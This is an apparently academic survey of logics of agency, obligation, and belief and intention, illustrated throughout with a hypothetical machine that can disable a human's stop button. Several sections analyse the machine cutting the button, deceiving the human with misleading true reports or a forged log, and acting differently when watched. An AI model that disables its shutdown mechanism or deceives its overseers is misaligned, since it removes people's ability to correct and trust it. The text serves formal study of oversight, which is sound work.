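One can also give up independence and let models omit some combinations of choices. The grid may then be incomplete, so the proof no longer works. The operator [C stit] then has the same truth condition as distributed knowledge, whose logic is decidable.

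A model that leaves out some combinations of choices can also be realistic. Two machines that run identical software on identical inputs always choose alike, so a model of them should leave out the combinations in which their choices differ. Standard stit logic can do this only by treating the two machines as one agent.

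## What agents ought to do

We can use stit logic to identify who brought about a dead button, but we need deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to express whether they did anything wrong. Von Wright established deontic logic as a branch of symbolic logic in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes the standard system, in which Oφ, "it ought to be that φ", is true in a state if φ is true in every state that is acceptable from there. People break rules, so Oφ → φ is not a law. But there is always at least one acceptable state, so Oφ and O¬φ are never both true.

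### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

The operator O is not indexed to an agent. To connect it with choices, we can give every history a value and count Oφ as true at a moment if φ is true on all the best histories through that moment. One candidate formalization of "agent i ought to see to it that φ" is then O[i stit]φ, "it ought to be that i sees to it that φ".

This formula separates some meanings that English expresses with the same words. "Albert ought to win the medal" may mean that Albert deserves to win, or that winning is his responsibility. *Session 10*, a set of course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, gives an example in which Albert can ensure that he performs well but not that he wins, so O win is true and O[Albert stit]win is false.

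But Horty (2001), in *Agency and deontic logic*, argues that this translation gets an agent's duties wrong. His counterexample is a gamble. In the course notes' version, winning is the best outcome, losing has value −20, and declining to gamble has value 5. On the best history the agent gambles and wins, so O[i stit]gamble is true. The formula depends only on the best histories, so the size of the possible loss makes no difference.

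The human at the stop button can face the same gamble. Suppose the value of a history depends only on the next mode, with live worth 2, off worth 1 and dead worth 0. The best histories begin with work+wait, so O[h stit]X ¬off is true in mode live, and the human ought to wait. But the machine may cut while the human waits, and pressing the button would guarantee a value of 1.

### Horty's dominance account

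In 1996 Horty proposed a different operator, based on how decision theorists compare choices under uncertainty. One choice *dominates* another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and better for at least one combination of their choices. If a combination leaves several histories open, "at least as good" means that every history under the first choice is at least as good as every history under the second. A choice is optimal if no other choice dominates it. The formula ⊙[i stit]φ, "i ought to see to it that φ", is true if every optimal choice of i guarantees φ.

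Here are the four outcomes in mode live with their values:

| | h waits | h presses |
|---|---|---|
| m works | live, 2 | off, 1 |
| m cuts | dead, 0 | off, 1 |

Working is better than cutting if the human waits and equally good if the human presses, so it dominates cutting and is the machine's only optimal choice. Working never leads to a dead button, so ⊙[m stit]X ¬dead is true.

Waiting is better for the human if the machine works, and pressing is better if it cuts. Neither choice dominates the other, so both are optimal, and the human has no duty to wait and no duty to press. This avoids advising the human to gamble, but because dominance does not depend on probabilities, the human has no duty to press even with good evidence that the machine is about to cut.

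Now let live be worth 1, dead 2 and off 0, with the same transition table as before. Cutting becomes better than working if the human waits, and the two are still equal if the human presses. So cutting dominates working, and the machine ought to see to it that the next mode is not live. It has no duty to make the button dead, because it cannot guarantee that. For the human, waiting now dominates pressing, so the human ought not to stop the machine. The logic derives duties from values that somebody supplies, and its theorems hold just as well for terrible values.

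The definition also applies to coalitions, whose duties do not always match those of their members. With the first set of values, the machine and the human together ought to see to it that the next mode is live. If the machine works and the human presses, both have done everything they individually ought to do, but the coalition has failed in its duty.

The opposite can happen too. In an example from Ruhr University Bochum, Rick and Morty satisfy their host if at least one of them brings wine, or if Rick brings snacks and Morty brings beer. Each ought to bring wine, because that works whatever the other does. If they bring snacks and beer instead, they fulfil their duty as a group, but each violates his individual duty.

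Reasoning by dominance is safe only if the cases do not depend on the choice. Suppose that studying raises a student's chance of passing from 10% to 80%. Slacking is better than studying both for those who pass (6 against 4) and for those who fail (2 against 0), so a student who reasoned by dominance would slack, even though studying has the higher expected value (3.2 against 2.4). Horty's definition avoids this mistake by using as cases only the simultaneous choices of other agents, which stit logic assumes to be independent of the agent's own. The assumption would fail for a human who presses when they see the machine reach for the wire.

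### Ought implies can

If an agent has finitely many choices, at least one is optimal. So if every optimal choice guarantees φ, the agent has a choice that guarantees φ, and ⊙[i stit]φ → Poss [i stit]φ is valid. This is one version of the principle that "ought" implies "can", which philosophers often credit to Kant.

There are others. Van Berkel and Lyon (2026), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, compare ten. (The paper went online in 2026, but it dates from around 2020, since it thanks the reviewers of that year's DEON conference on deontic logic.) Write O_iφ for "it ought to be the case for agent i that φ". Each reading makes a different demand whenever O_iφ is true:

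| Reading of "can" | What must be true | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | i has no duty to the contrary | ¬O_i¬φ |
| Actual possibility | φ can still come true | Poss φ |
| Ability | i has a choice that guarantees φ | Poss [i stit]φ |
| Violability | φ can still turn out false | Poss ¬φ |
| Refrainability | i can refrain from seeing to φ | Poss [i stit]¬[i stit]φ |
| Opportunity | φ can still go either way | Poss φ ∧ Poss ¬φ |
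| Ability and opportunity | i can guarantee φ, and φ can also turn out false | Poss [i stit]φ ∧ Poss ¬φ |
| Control | i can guarantee φ and can guarantee ¬φ | Poss [i stit]φ ∧ Poss [i stit]¬φ |
| Normative possibility | φ ought to be possible | O_i Poss φ |
| Normative ability | i ought to be able to guarantee φ | O_i Poss [i stit]φ |

Which duties an agent can have depends on which of these readings we accept. The machine's duty to keep the button from going dead passes the test of ability and opportunity, because working prevents a dead button and cutting may lead to one. It fails the test of control, because the machine cannot guarantee a dead button. The control reading therefore rules out this duty, which seems a good reason to reject that reading. A duty on the human to keep the mode live passes the test of actual possibility, because the mode may stay live, but already fails the test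 of ability, because no choice of the human's guarantees that it will.

Some philosophers find even the weakest reading too strong. E. J. Lemmon rejected it because people in moral dilemmas seem to have conflicting duties. The last two readings require only that the agent *ought* to have the possibility or the ability. An operator whose button is broken could then still have a duty to stop the machine, as long as the button works in every ideal state.

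Van Berkel and Lyon use proof systems to work out which readings entail which others. The ability reading, for instance, entails the logical and actual possibility readings, while normative ability is independent of all three. Readings that require a duty to be possible to violate cause a technical problem, because the basic logic makes every tautology obligatory and nobody can violate a tautology. Van Berkel and Lyon therefore restrict these readings to obligations that can be violated, which makes the violability reading true by definition. They concede that this solution may seem ad hoc.

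None of the ten formulas mentions knowledge. Suppose a history is worth 1 if it achieves the human's goal from the section on knowledge, off ↔ harmful, at the next step, and 0 otherwise. Then ⊙[h stit]X(off ↔ harmful) is true in both live states, because in each of them the action that achieves the goal dominates the other. The human knows about this duty but not which action fulfils it. Horty raised the same difficulty with puzzles about betting on a hidden coin. In response, *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) distinguishes what an agent objectively ought to do, given the facts, from what the agent subjectively ought to do, given what they know. Neither pressing nor waiting dominates the other across both states that the human considers possible, so the human has no subjective duty to do either.

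### Learning to act under an obligation

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, add an obligation that limits how the agent may do so. They start from a Markov decision process, which is a set of states with the actions available in each, the probability of each result, and a reward for entering each state. A policy picks one action for every state. The translation into a stit model works as follows:

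1. The starting state becomes the first moment of a tree, and its possible successors become the next moments. A state that the agent visits twice becomes two moments.
2. The actions available in a state become the agent's choices at the corresponding moment. Chance covers everything else, including other agents.
3. The value of a choice is the expected total reward if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less.
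4. The agent ought to see to it that φ if φ is true when the agent follows an optimal policy.

Because this logic compares choices by expected value instead of dominance, it determines what the agent ought to do even when neither choice dominates the other. The formula φ may itself contain probabilities. A typical requirement is that the robot has at least a 0.85 probability of reaching its goal without first entering a hazard.

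The learning problem is to find the highest-reward policy that satisfies such a requirement. The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies it and goes through the states one at a time. In each state, it discards the actions that make the probability of success from that state too low, then switches to the best remaining action if that increases the reward. It stops when no switch would increase the reward. Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that the final policy satisfies the requirement and is a local optimum, meaning no permitted change in a single state would improve it.

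The proof has a gap because the requirement concerns the starting state, but the algorithm applies the threshold separately in each state. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and the robot reaches a corridor with probability 0.8 and otherwise gets stuck. From the corridor, a slow route always leads to the goal, while a fast route with a higher reward leads there with probability 0.8. The slow route satisfies the requirement. The fast route meets the threshold in the corridor, but switching to it lowers the probability of reaching the goal from the start to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Rechecking the probability from the starting state before every switch would prevent this.

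The experiments used models small enough to find the best permitted policy by trying every one. In a model with four states, the first policy reached its target with probability 0.44 and had a value of 69.98. Two changes produced the best policy, which always reached the target and had a value of 71.05. In a six-state model of a robot on a grid, the algorithm got stuck at a policy with a value of 26.03, while the best policy had a value of 78.71. Random exploration can help the algorithm escape these local optima. For the requirement about the hazard, the algorithm found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs with the best amount of exploration.

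In this logic, duties are supposed to follow from values, but here an engineer writes the duty as a formula, and nobody specifies the values behind it. Makarova and Abbas suggest that a second, implicit reward could generate the duty. They also suspect that for some requirements, no reward for individual steps would be enough. We would then have to assign values to whole histories, and we would need a criterion, such as the formula itself, to decide which histories deserve a high value. They acknowledge that this circularity seems to make the values unnecessary, which contradicts the basic premise of obligation in stit logic.

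Writing the formula also takes judgement. In their example of a home-care robot, breakfast should follow the shower on most days, medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and the robot may let the person linger over coffee. Whoever writes the formula has to decide what probability "most days" stands for.

### Duties and powers in law

Formalizing a statute's norms requires interpreting its wording. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) examines which logics are needed to represent the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The Act expresses obligations with "shall", prohibitions with "shall not", and permissions with "may" or "is empowered to". It also refers to particular agents, their beliefs, time limits, exceptions and matters of degree, often in the same sentence.

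Duties that arise when somebody has violated another duty are a well-known problem for deontic logic. Providers must ensure that high-risk systems comply with the Act, and must take corrective action if a system does not. Lawniczak and Benzmüller set out such cases in four lines:

1. O comply. The system ought to comply.
2. ¬comply → O correct. If it does not, the provider ought to correct it.
3. O(comply → ¬correct). It ought to be that if the system complies, the provider does not correct it.
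4. ¬comply. The system does not comply.

In standard deontic logic, lines 1 and 3 imply O ¬correct, while lines 2 and 4 imply O correct, and these cannot both be true. Lawniczak and Benzmüller therefore used a logic that separates ideal from actual obligations. They encoded an example of this kind in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which proved that the provider of a non-compliant system ought to inform the authorities. It also confirmed that the premises were consistent and found a counterexample to the claim that the system ought to kill everyone, which would have followed from contradictory premises.

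The contradiction depends on line 3, which the formalizers treat as implicit in the Act. They mention in a note that "need not" may be a better reading than "must not". Line 3 would then be comply → ¬O correct, and the four lines would be consistent even in standard deontic logic.

Other encoding choices change who has a duty. Under the Act, providers must take action when they "consider or have reason to consider" that a system does not conform, but the encoded duty depends on whether the system actually conforms. In the encoding, the provider of a nonconforming system therefore has a duty even with no reason to suspect a problem, a duty the Act does not impose.

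The encoding of Article 5, which prohibits certain uses of AI, has similar discrepancies. The article bans manipulative systems whose objective *or effect* is to distort people's behaviour, but the encoded rule mentions only the objective. The encoded ban on social scoring covers only systems that public authorities use, a restriction absent from the article as quoted, so a company's scoring system would pass the check. The software reasoned correctly from its rules but could not compare them with the text of the Act.

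Reasoning about the duties of particular agents proved harder to automate. Lawniczak and Benzmüller encoded the logic from van Berkel and Lyon's *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019), in which the modeller marks the ideal outcomes directly instead of assigning values. The software proved most of the axioms and refuted none, but it found no model, so it could not confirm that the encoding was consistent. The logic presumably has only infinite models, which existing model finders cannot handle.

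Shuge Rong and Yifeng Ding take a similar approach to duty in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, the decidable logic mentioned in the section on stit. At each moment, the modeller marks at least one of every agent's choices as allowed, and O_iφ is true if all of i's allowed choices guarantee φ. Rong and Ding use this logic to express the legal relations that the jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished:

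- **Duty and claim:** O_b[b stit]apology means that b has a duty to apologize. If b owes the apology to a, the same formula expresses a's claim against b.
- **Power:** Suppose b has offered to sell a phone to a. By accepting, a can create duties for both of them, which we can write as Poss [a stit]X(O_a[a stit]pay ∧ O_b[b stit]deliver).

The first formula does not record to whom b owes the apology. In the second, Poss covers what a can physically do, and Rong and Ding acknowledge that legal power is different. A trespasser may be able to press a stop button without authority to order a shutdown.

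Formalizing a right can also reveal an ambiguity that only a lawyer can resolve. "a is free to publish an article" may mean either that a has no duty to prevent its publication, ¬O_a[a stit]¬published, or that a has no duty to refrain from publishing it, ¬O_a¬[a stit]published. An author who has promised not to publish the article personally, but may let somebody else publish it, is free only in the first sense.

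## What agents believe, want and intend

The AI Act's ban on manipulative systems mentions both their objective and their effect. The operators introduced so far can express an effect, but expressing an objective requires operators that describe what an agent is aiming at. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) logics have such operators.

Logics of belief, desire and intention go back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argues that the many philosophers who had tried to reduce intentions to desires and beliefs overlooked planning. People decide in advance what they will do, sometimes choosing between equally attractive options, and then organize other activities around the decision. Intentions can play this role only if they are consistent with each other and with the agent's beliefs. Someone can reasonably want to play basketball and finish a paper today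 while knowing there is time for only one, but intending to do both would be irrational.

Agents also tend not to reconsider their intentions, and they make further plans to carry them out. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) gives the example of someone who decides in autumn to visit Paris in spring. Over the following months they pick a weekend, a train and a hotel, but don't keep asking whether to go.

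### Intention as a persistent goal

In 1990 the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque turned part of this theory into a logic in *Intention is choice with commitment*. In this logic, each possible world is a single history. B_iφ, "i believes φ", is true if φ is true in every history that i considers possible. Beliefs, unlike knowledge, may be false, but they never contradict each other. The agent selects the histories it prefers from among these, and Pref_iφ is true if φ is true in every history selected. An agent therefore "prefers" everything it believes, including things it would rather change.

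Intention then takes three definitions, which Meyer and colleagues give in a slightly simplified form:

- Achievement goal: AGoal_iφ = Pref_i Fφ ∧ B_i¬φ. The agent prefers that φ eventually be true and believes that it is false now.
- Persistent goal: PGoal_iφ = AGoal_iφ ∧ (AGoal_iφ U (B_iφ ∨ B_i G¬φ)). The agent keeps the goal until it believes that φ is true or that φ will never be true.
- Intention: Int_iφ is true if φ is a persistent goal of i and i believes that some action of its own will make φ true.

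Bratman had argued that intentions are not reducible to other attitudes, so Meyer and colleagues call this construction surprising. The simplified version also makes agents too stubborn. Suppose a student without a key plans to climb over the dormitory wall, and another student arrives and opens the door. The first student has not climbed the wall and still could, so the simplified version requires the student to keep that goal, even though there is no longer any reason to climb. Cohen and Levesque's original definition has an extra clause that lets an agent drop a goal for a reason like this.

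### Three separate attitudes

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, stay closer to Bratman. They give belief, goal and intention separate operators, none defined in terms of the others. Their possible worlds are trees, as in stit logic. An agent unsure of the facts considers several trees possible, and the branches within each tree represent what can still happen, depending on what the agent does.

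The attitudes are connected by pruning. For every tree that the agent considers possible, there must be a goal tree that consists of some of its branches, and for every goal tree an intention tree that consists of some of *its* branches. It follows that an agent who intends to reach φ believes that φ is possible. In the notation of stit logic, the steps are:

1. Int_i Sett Fφ. The agent intends that φ will come true.
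2. Int_i Poss Fφ. Whatever happens on every history happens on some history.
3. Goal_i Poss Fφ. Each goal tree contains all the branches of some intention tree.
4. B_i Poss Fφ. Each tree that i considers possible contains all the branches of some goal tree.

How long an intention lasts is a separate question, and Rao and Georgeff offer a choice of axioms.

| Kind of commitment | The agent keeps intending φ until |
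|---|---|
| blind | it believes φ |
| single-minded | it believes φ, or no longer believes that φ is possible |
| open-minded | it believes φ, or no longer has φ as a goal |

Suppose the human at the stop button intends to stop the machine but waits too long, and the machine disables the button. The human sees that the button no longer works and now believes G¬off, meaning that the machine will never be off. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the human may then give up the goal, as may a single-minded human. An open-minded human could have given it up earlier, for example after deciding that the task didn't matter.

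By the four steps above, nobody can intend what they believe to be impossible. A blindly committed human who keeps pressing a dead button to stop the machine must therefore keep believing that the machine can be stopped. The axioms rule out a blindly committed human who sees that the button is dead and realizes that the machine can't be stopped. Rao and Georgeff also assume that no intention lasts forever, and they prove that a blindly committed agent inevitably comes to believe it has succeeded, which would be false if the goal were impossible.

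Branching time helps with another puzzle, in which a girl called Little Nell is in mortal danger. Her rescuer reasons, "I intend to save her, and my plans work, so she will be safe. I can therefore drop my intention." A careless formalization with only one future allows this reasoning. In a tree of possible futures, the rescuer believes only that Nell is safe on some branches, and so has no reason to drop the intention.

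### Did the machine intend to disable the button?

Suppose the machine cuts the button's cable to save power. It is sure that the human will not press, so it believes that saving power in this way will leave the button dead. Does it intend the button to be dead? If intentions were closed under belief, it would have to:

Int_iφ ∧ B_i G(φ → ψ) → Int_iψ

Under this law, patients would also intend the pain they expect at the dentist's. Bratman gives the example of a runner who expects a marathon to wear down their sneakers but does not intend to wear them down.

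The law is not valid in Cohen and Levesque's logic, but most of the argument for the unwanted conclusion goes through:

1. Pref_m F saving. This is part of intending to save power.
2. B_m G(saving → dead). The machine expects the side effect.
3. Pref_m G(saving → dead). The machine prefers whatever it believes.
4. Pref_m F dead. This follows from 1 and 3.
5. B_m ¬dead. The button still works.
6. AGoal_m dead. This follows from 4 and 5.

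A dead button is therefore an achievement goal of the machine, but it may not be a persistent one. If the machine later learns of a backup cable, it stops believing line 2 and can drop the goal of a dead button while continuing to save power. But Rao and Georgeff object that some agents never lose the belief. If the machine goes on believing line 2 and its plan succeeds, the goal lasts until the machine believes that the button is dead, so the definition counts the dead button as intended. It seems wrong that two machines with the same plans and attitudes today could differ in what they intend only because one of them will read a wiring diagram tomorrow.

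Rao and Georgeff avoid this by dropping the assumption behind line 3. Every tree that the machine considers possible must contain a goal tree, but there may also be goal and intention trees that don't come from any tree it considers possible. If the cable is cut and the button still works in even one intention tree, "m intends a dead button" is false, no matter how firmly and permanently the machine expects a dead button.

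A drawback is that the extra tree describes a situation that the machine is certain is not actual, and it is hard to say why such a tree should bear on what the machine intends. Bratman also held that it is irrational to intend something while believing that it will not happen, but not irrational to intend it without believing that it will. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (1991) that their first logic captures only a weak form of this asymmetry.

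One closure law remains valid in their logic:

Int_iφ ∧ Int_i(φ → ψ) → Int_iψ

Agents also intend everything that is true in all trees. If the modeller treats "a cut cable means a dead button" as a law that every tree must obey, the law rules out the extra tree, and the machine intends the dead button after all. Whether the machine intends the dead button therefore depends on whether the modeller wrote the connection as a law or as one of the machine's beliefs. Chen and Liu (1999), in *A Logic of Intention*, abandon accessible worlds for this reason and report that their logic blocks all side effects except those in what they call "absorbent forms".

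Bratman's own test is what the agent is disposed to do. A runner who intends to reach the track by nine will work out how to get there, but will not look for ways to wear down the sneakers. Similarly, if the button still worked after the cut, a machine that only wanted to save power would not look for another way to disable it. Neither logic includes this test, although it seems closer to what we mean by the question.

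Some moral theories give the distinction great weight, such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces Bratman's pair of cases, in which one bomber attacks a school to terrorize the enemy, and another attacks a munitions plant knowing that the school next door will be destroyed. Peet (2023) argues in *Contrastive Intentions* that one always intends an action rather than some alternative. If so, the question "Did the machine intend to cut the cable?" is incomplete unless it specifies the alternative.

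An agent can still be responsible for a side effect it expects but does not intend. Rao and Georgeff's dental patient, who expects pain, can decide to bring a painkiller, and a machine that expects the button to stop working could warn the human. Bratman adds that we can do something intentionally without intending it. If the sneakers are a family heirloom and the runner notices the damage during the race, the runner ruins them intentionally.

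### Lying and misleading

With operators for belief and intention, we can define several kinds of deception. Let i be the speaker and j the listener.

- **Lying:** i tells j that φ, and B_i¬φ ∧ Int_i B_jφ. The speaker believes that φ is false and intends the listener to believe it.
- **Misleading with a truth:** i tells j that φ, and B_iφ ∧ B_i¬ψ ∧ Int_i B_jψ. The speaker believes what they say but intends the listener to draw a false conclusion, ψ.
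- **Deceiving:** ¬ψ ∧ B_i¬ψ ∧ Int_i B_jψ ∧ [i stit]X B_jψ. The speaker intends the listener to believe something false, and sees to it that they do.

Suppose the task is harmful and the human, who cannot see this, asks about it. "The task is harmless" would be a lie. "All of yesterday's tasks were harmless" might be true, but the human may still leave the machine running because of it. A lie that nobody believes doesn't deceive anyone, and an agent can deceive without speaking, for example by forging a log.

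Each definition contains an intention, so the side-effect problem applies here too. Suppose the machine has to report each morning on the previous day's tasks, and it foresees that the human will draw the wrong conclusion. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the machine need not intend the misunderstanding, but in Cohen and Levesque's it may count as a deceiver simply because it never stops expecting the misunderstanding.

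Standard languages for messages between software agents do not allow for lies. In FIPA-ACL, for example, an agent may "inform" another of something only if the sender believes it. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement and classifies statements by whether the speaker believes them and whether they are true.

| | True | False |
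|---|---|---|
| Speaker believes it | objective truth | erroneous truth |
| Speaker does not | erroneous lie | objective lie |

A simplified version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* illustrates the scheme. During the Spanish Civil War, Falangist interrogators ask the prisoner Pablo where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house, but Ramon is in the cemetery. Pablo first says "Madrid", an objective lie. Pressed again, he says "the cemetery", an erroneous lie that leads the Falangists to Ramon, whom they kill.

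A program works out what follows from each possible answer, once according to Pablo's beliefs and once according to the facts. It then applies five moral tests, three of them based on a 1790s dispute between Immanuel Kant and Benjamin Constant about lying to a murderer.

| Test | "Madrid" | "The cemetery" |
|---|---|---|
| Never be dishonest and never enable a killing (Kant) | forbidden | forbidden |
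| Lie only to those who do not deserve the truth (Constant) | permitted | permitted |
| Lie only if you expect the truth to do more harm (Constant, second version) | permitted | permitted |
| Choose the best expected consequences | permitted | forbidden |
| Choose the best actual consequences | permitted | forbidden |

A killing counts as −4 and lesser harm as −3. Pablo expects the truth to get Ramon killed, and expects to be punished when the search of the cemetery fails. "Madrid" is the only answer he thinks harmless, because he could escape while the Falangists are searching there. If the questioner is a friend with a private motive for killing Ramon, the first version of Constant's test forbids lying, because the friend is not a murderer by nature, but the second version still permits it. Icard and colleagues only had to change facts in the program, not rules, to get this result.

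Their model has no operator for the intention to deceive, and instead checks whether a statement matches what the speaker believes. So it would classify the machine's remark about yesterday's tasks as an objective truth, a category that satisfies even Kant's rule about honesty. The model also treats anything a speaker doesn't believe as something the speaker thinks is false, so it cannot represent people who talk without caring whether they are right. A safety test based on this classification would miss an agent that deceives only with true statements.

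### Checking programs that have beliefs and intentions

In BDI programming languages, beliefs, desires and intentions are data. A program in the language CAN has a set of current beliefs, a set of requests it has yet to handle (its desires), and a set of partly executed plans (its intentions). Each plan in its library specifies an event that triggers it, a condition that must be true, and the steps to take. The program repeatedly updates its beliefs from its sensors, selects a plan and carries out a step.

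CAN also has a counterpart to the persistent goal. The command goal(φ, P, ψ) repeats the program P until the success condition φ or the failure condition ψ is true.

In *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues check BDI agent programs against a changing environment. A simulation covers one run in one environment, and earlier verification methods covered every run but only in a limited selection of environments. Archibald and colleagues describe the environment as an automaton that gives the set of possible next states for each state. A model checker then examines every combination of what the program and the environment can do.

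Their example is a drone that patrols until it detects an object and then returns to base. In harsh weather it should park and wait. An object may appear and the weather may turn harsh at any time. The safety requirement is that the drone never returns through harsh weather:

¬Poss F(harsh ∧ ¬returned ∧ XX returned)

The requirement has two X's because the drone needs one step to act and another to perceive the result. The first design violated the requirement in two ways. If an object appeared while the drone was dealing with bad weather, the detection goal succeeded and the drone flew home at once. If the weather turned harsh just after a detection, nothing in the program made the drone check the weather again. In the corrected design, the detection goal succeeds only in good weather, and returning is a goal that the drone interrupts when the weather is harsh.

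| | First design | Corrected design |
|---|---|---|
| Never returns in harsh weather | false | true |
| Always finishes its mission | false | false |
| Registers every request | true | true |
| Starts work on every registered request | true | true |
| States in the combined model | 167 | 282 |
| Transitions | 242 | 373 |
| Time to build the model | 54 s | 129 s |

The mission may never finish because there may never be an object to find, or because the weather may turn harsh whenever the drone is about to move. The failure condition of the detection goal is "false", so the drone cannot abandon the goal before achieving it. This is blind commitment without the assumption that intentions end. Using a time limit as the failure condition would let the drone abandon the goal when time runs out.

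"Every environment" means every course of events that the automaton allows. In this automaton, harsh weather always clears after the drone has waited, and only then, so the proof does not cover a storm that outlasts the wait. Archibald and colleagues also assume that the drone perceives the whole environment correctly, so a drone with a faulty weather sensor could follow the verified program and still fly home through a storm.

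### Agents without a list of beliefs

The model checker could use the drone's beliefs and intentions because the drone's programmers had written them as separate parts of the program. A trained neural network has numerical weights instead, and nobody wrote down which of them, if any, amount to a belief that the button works. One might conclude that BDI logics don't apply to it.

The usual reply is that the operators can describe an agent from outside. Singh, Rao and Georgeff, in *Formal Methods in DAI*, note that a designer can use a logic to reason about an agent that does no explicit reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called a similar strategy the intentional stance, which Meyer and colleagues describe as interpreting an entity's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, "the machine intends the button to be dead" is a hypothesis about how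 the machine behaves across many situations.

Bratman's test suggests how to examine that hypothesis. We could install a backup cable, let the machine find out about it, and see whether it cuts that one too. We could also give it another way to save the same amount of power. If it uses that method and leaves the button alone, it probably had no interest in the button.

Behaviour is evidence of an intention only if we also make assumptions about beliefs. A machine that leaves the backup cable alone may not want to disable the button, may not understand what the cable does, or may believe it is being watched. Further experiments can separate these explanations one at a time, but they cover only the situations we test. We could also build a BDI model that fits all the observations and run a model checker on it. The result would hold for every situation in the model, but would apply to the machine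 only as far as the model correctly predicts its behaviour.

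## Where the agent ends and the environment begins

Every logic described so far takes the agents and their actions as given. The designer of the stop-button model decided that a machine works or cuts and a human waits or presses before anyone wrote a formula. But "the machine" could be a program, the computer that runs it, or the computer together with its power supply, and none of these logics helps us choose between these options.

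Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that most theories of rational action have this weakness. They compare Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who acts in the real world. Alexei affects the game only through the controller, can hold the whole game in his mind, and never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, and she has no clearly defined controller or screen. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store a full description of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so the world can alter her and she can alter herself.

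The stop-button machine is more like Alexei. It can tell all six states apart, so it has complete information about a world that includes itself. In mode off, the transition table still lists working and cutting as its options, although a stopped machine cannot choose. The human can stop it but cannot edit its program. We could add states for different versions of the program, but we would still have to decide which moves belong to the machine. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, once we can imagine putting different agents into a problem, we have divided the world into an agent and everything else, "which is most of the work".

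### One world, several tables

Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames keeps the division but allows many versions of it. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* presents each frame as one way of carving up the world. A frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that gives a world a·e for every a in A and e in E. We can write it as a table with the agent's options as rows. Here is mode live with the machine as the agent and the possible next modes as worlds:

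| | h waits | h presses |
|---|---|---|
| m works | live | off |
| m cuts | dead | off |

Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines four properties that a set S of worlds can have:

- S is **ensurable** if some row lies entirely inside S.
- S is **preventable** if some row lies entirely outside S.
- S is **controllable** if it is both ensurable and preventable.
- S is **observable** if the agent can follow every policy of the form "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁". For any options a₀ and a₁, there must be an option a that gives the same world as a₀ wherever a's own result is in S, and the same world as a₁ everywhere else.

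For example, an agent who can only take an umbrella or leave it at home cannot observe whether it is raining. If we add the options "take it only if it rains" and "take it only if it is sunny", rain becomes observable.

Swapping the rows and columns of the live table makes the human the agent and the machine the environment:

| | m works | m cuts |
|---|---|---|
| h waits | live | dead |
| h presses | off | off |

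Leaving aside the empty set and the set of all three modes, the two agents compare as follows:

| Set of next modes | For the machine | For the human |
|---|---|---|
| {off} | observable | controllable |
| {live, dead} | observable | controllable |
| {live, off} | ensurable | ensurable |
| {dead, off} | ensurable | ensurable |
| {live} | preventable | preventable |
| {dead} | preventable | preventable |

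"Ensurable" means the same as one-step ability in coalition logic. Both definitions require some choice that works against every choice of the others, so the formula ⟪m⟫Xφ is true in mode live exactly if the set of next modes in which φ is true is ensurable for the machine. An effectivity function lists the ensurable sets for each coalition, and *Model Theory and Proof Theory of Coalgebraic Predicate Logic* (2017) notes that these lists reproduce the standard semantics of coalition logic. If the rows are whole strategies and the entries whole histories, the same definition covers ability over time, as in ATL.

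### What "observable" means

The machine can neither ensure nor prevent {off}, since each of its rows contains "off" and another mode. But {off} is observable. For example, the machine can follow the policy "work if the next mode is off, otherwise cut" by cutting. If the human presses, the result is off, just as it would be if the machine worked, and if the human waits, the result is dead, as the policy requires. The machine can likewise follow the opposite policy, "cut if the next mode is off, otherwise work", by working.

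This is a strange kind of observation, because the machine and the human choose simultaneously and the machine doesn't see the press. It can follow any policy for that case only because its actions then make no difference. In Garrabrant's example, a meteor may destroy the earth before the agent is born. The agent counts as observing whether the meteor strikes, even though the agent never exists in the world where it does. An observable set is better understood as one about which the agent needs no further information, whereas epistemic logic describes what the agent has information about.

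In any frame with at least one column, no set is both observable and controllable:

1. Suppose S is observable, and some column contains a world outside S, from option a₀, and a world inside S, from option a₁.
2. The agent then has an option for "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁". In that column, its result would be outside S if it were inside, and inside S if it were outside. This is impossible.
3. So every column lies entirely inside or entirely outside an observable set.
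4. If S is controllable, one row lies inside S and another lies outside it, so every column is mixed. S is therefore not observable.

### Moving the boundary

Suppose the machine consists of a planner, which proposes to work or to cut, and a filter, which allows or blocks any cut. If we treat only the planner as the agent, the filter is part of the environment, along with the human.

| | allow, wait | block, wait | allow, press | block, press |
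|---|---|---|---|---|
| planner proposes work | live | live | off | off |
| planner proposes cut | dead | live | off | off |

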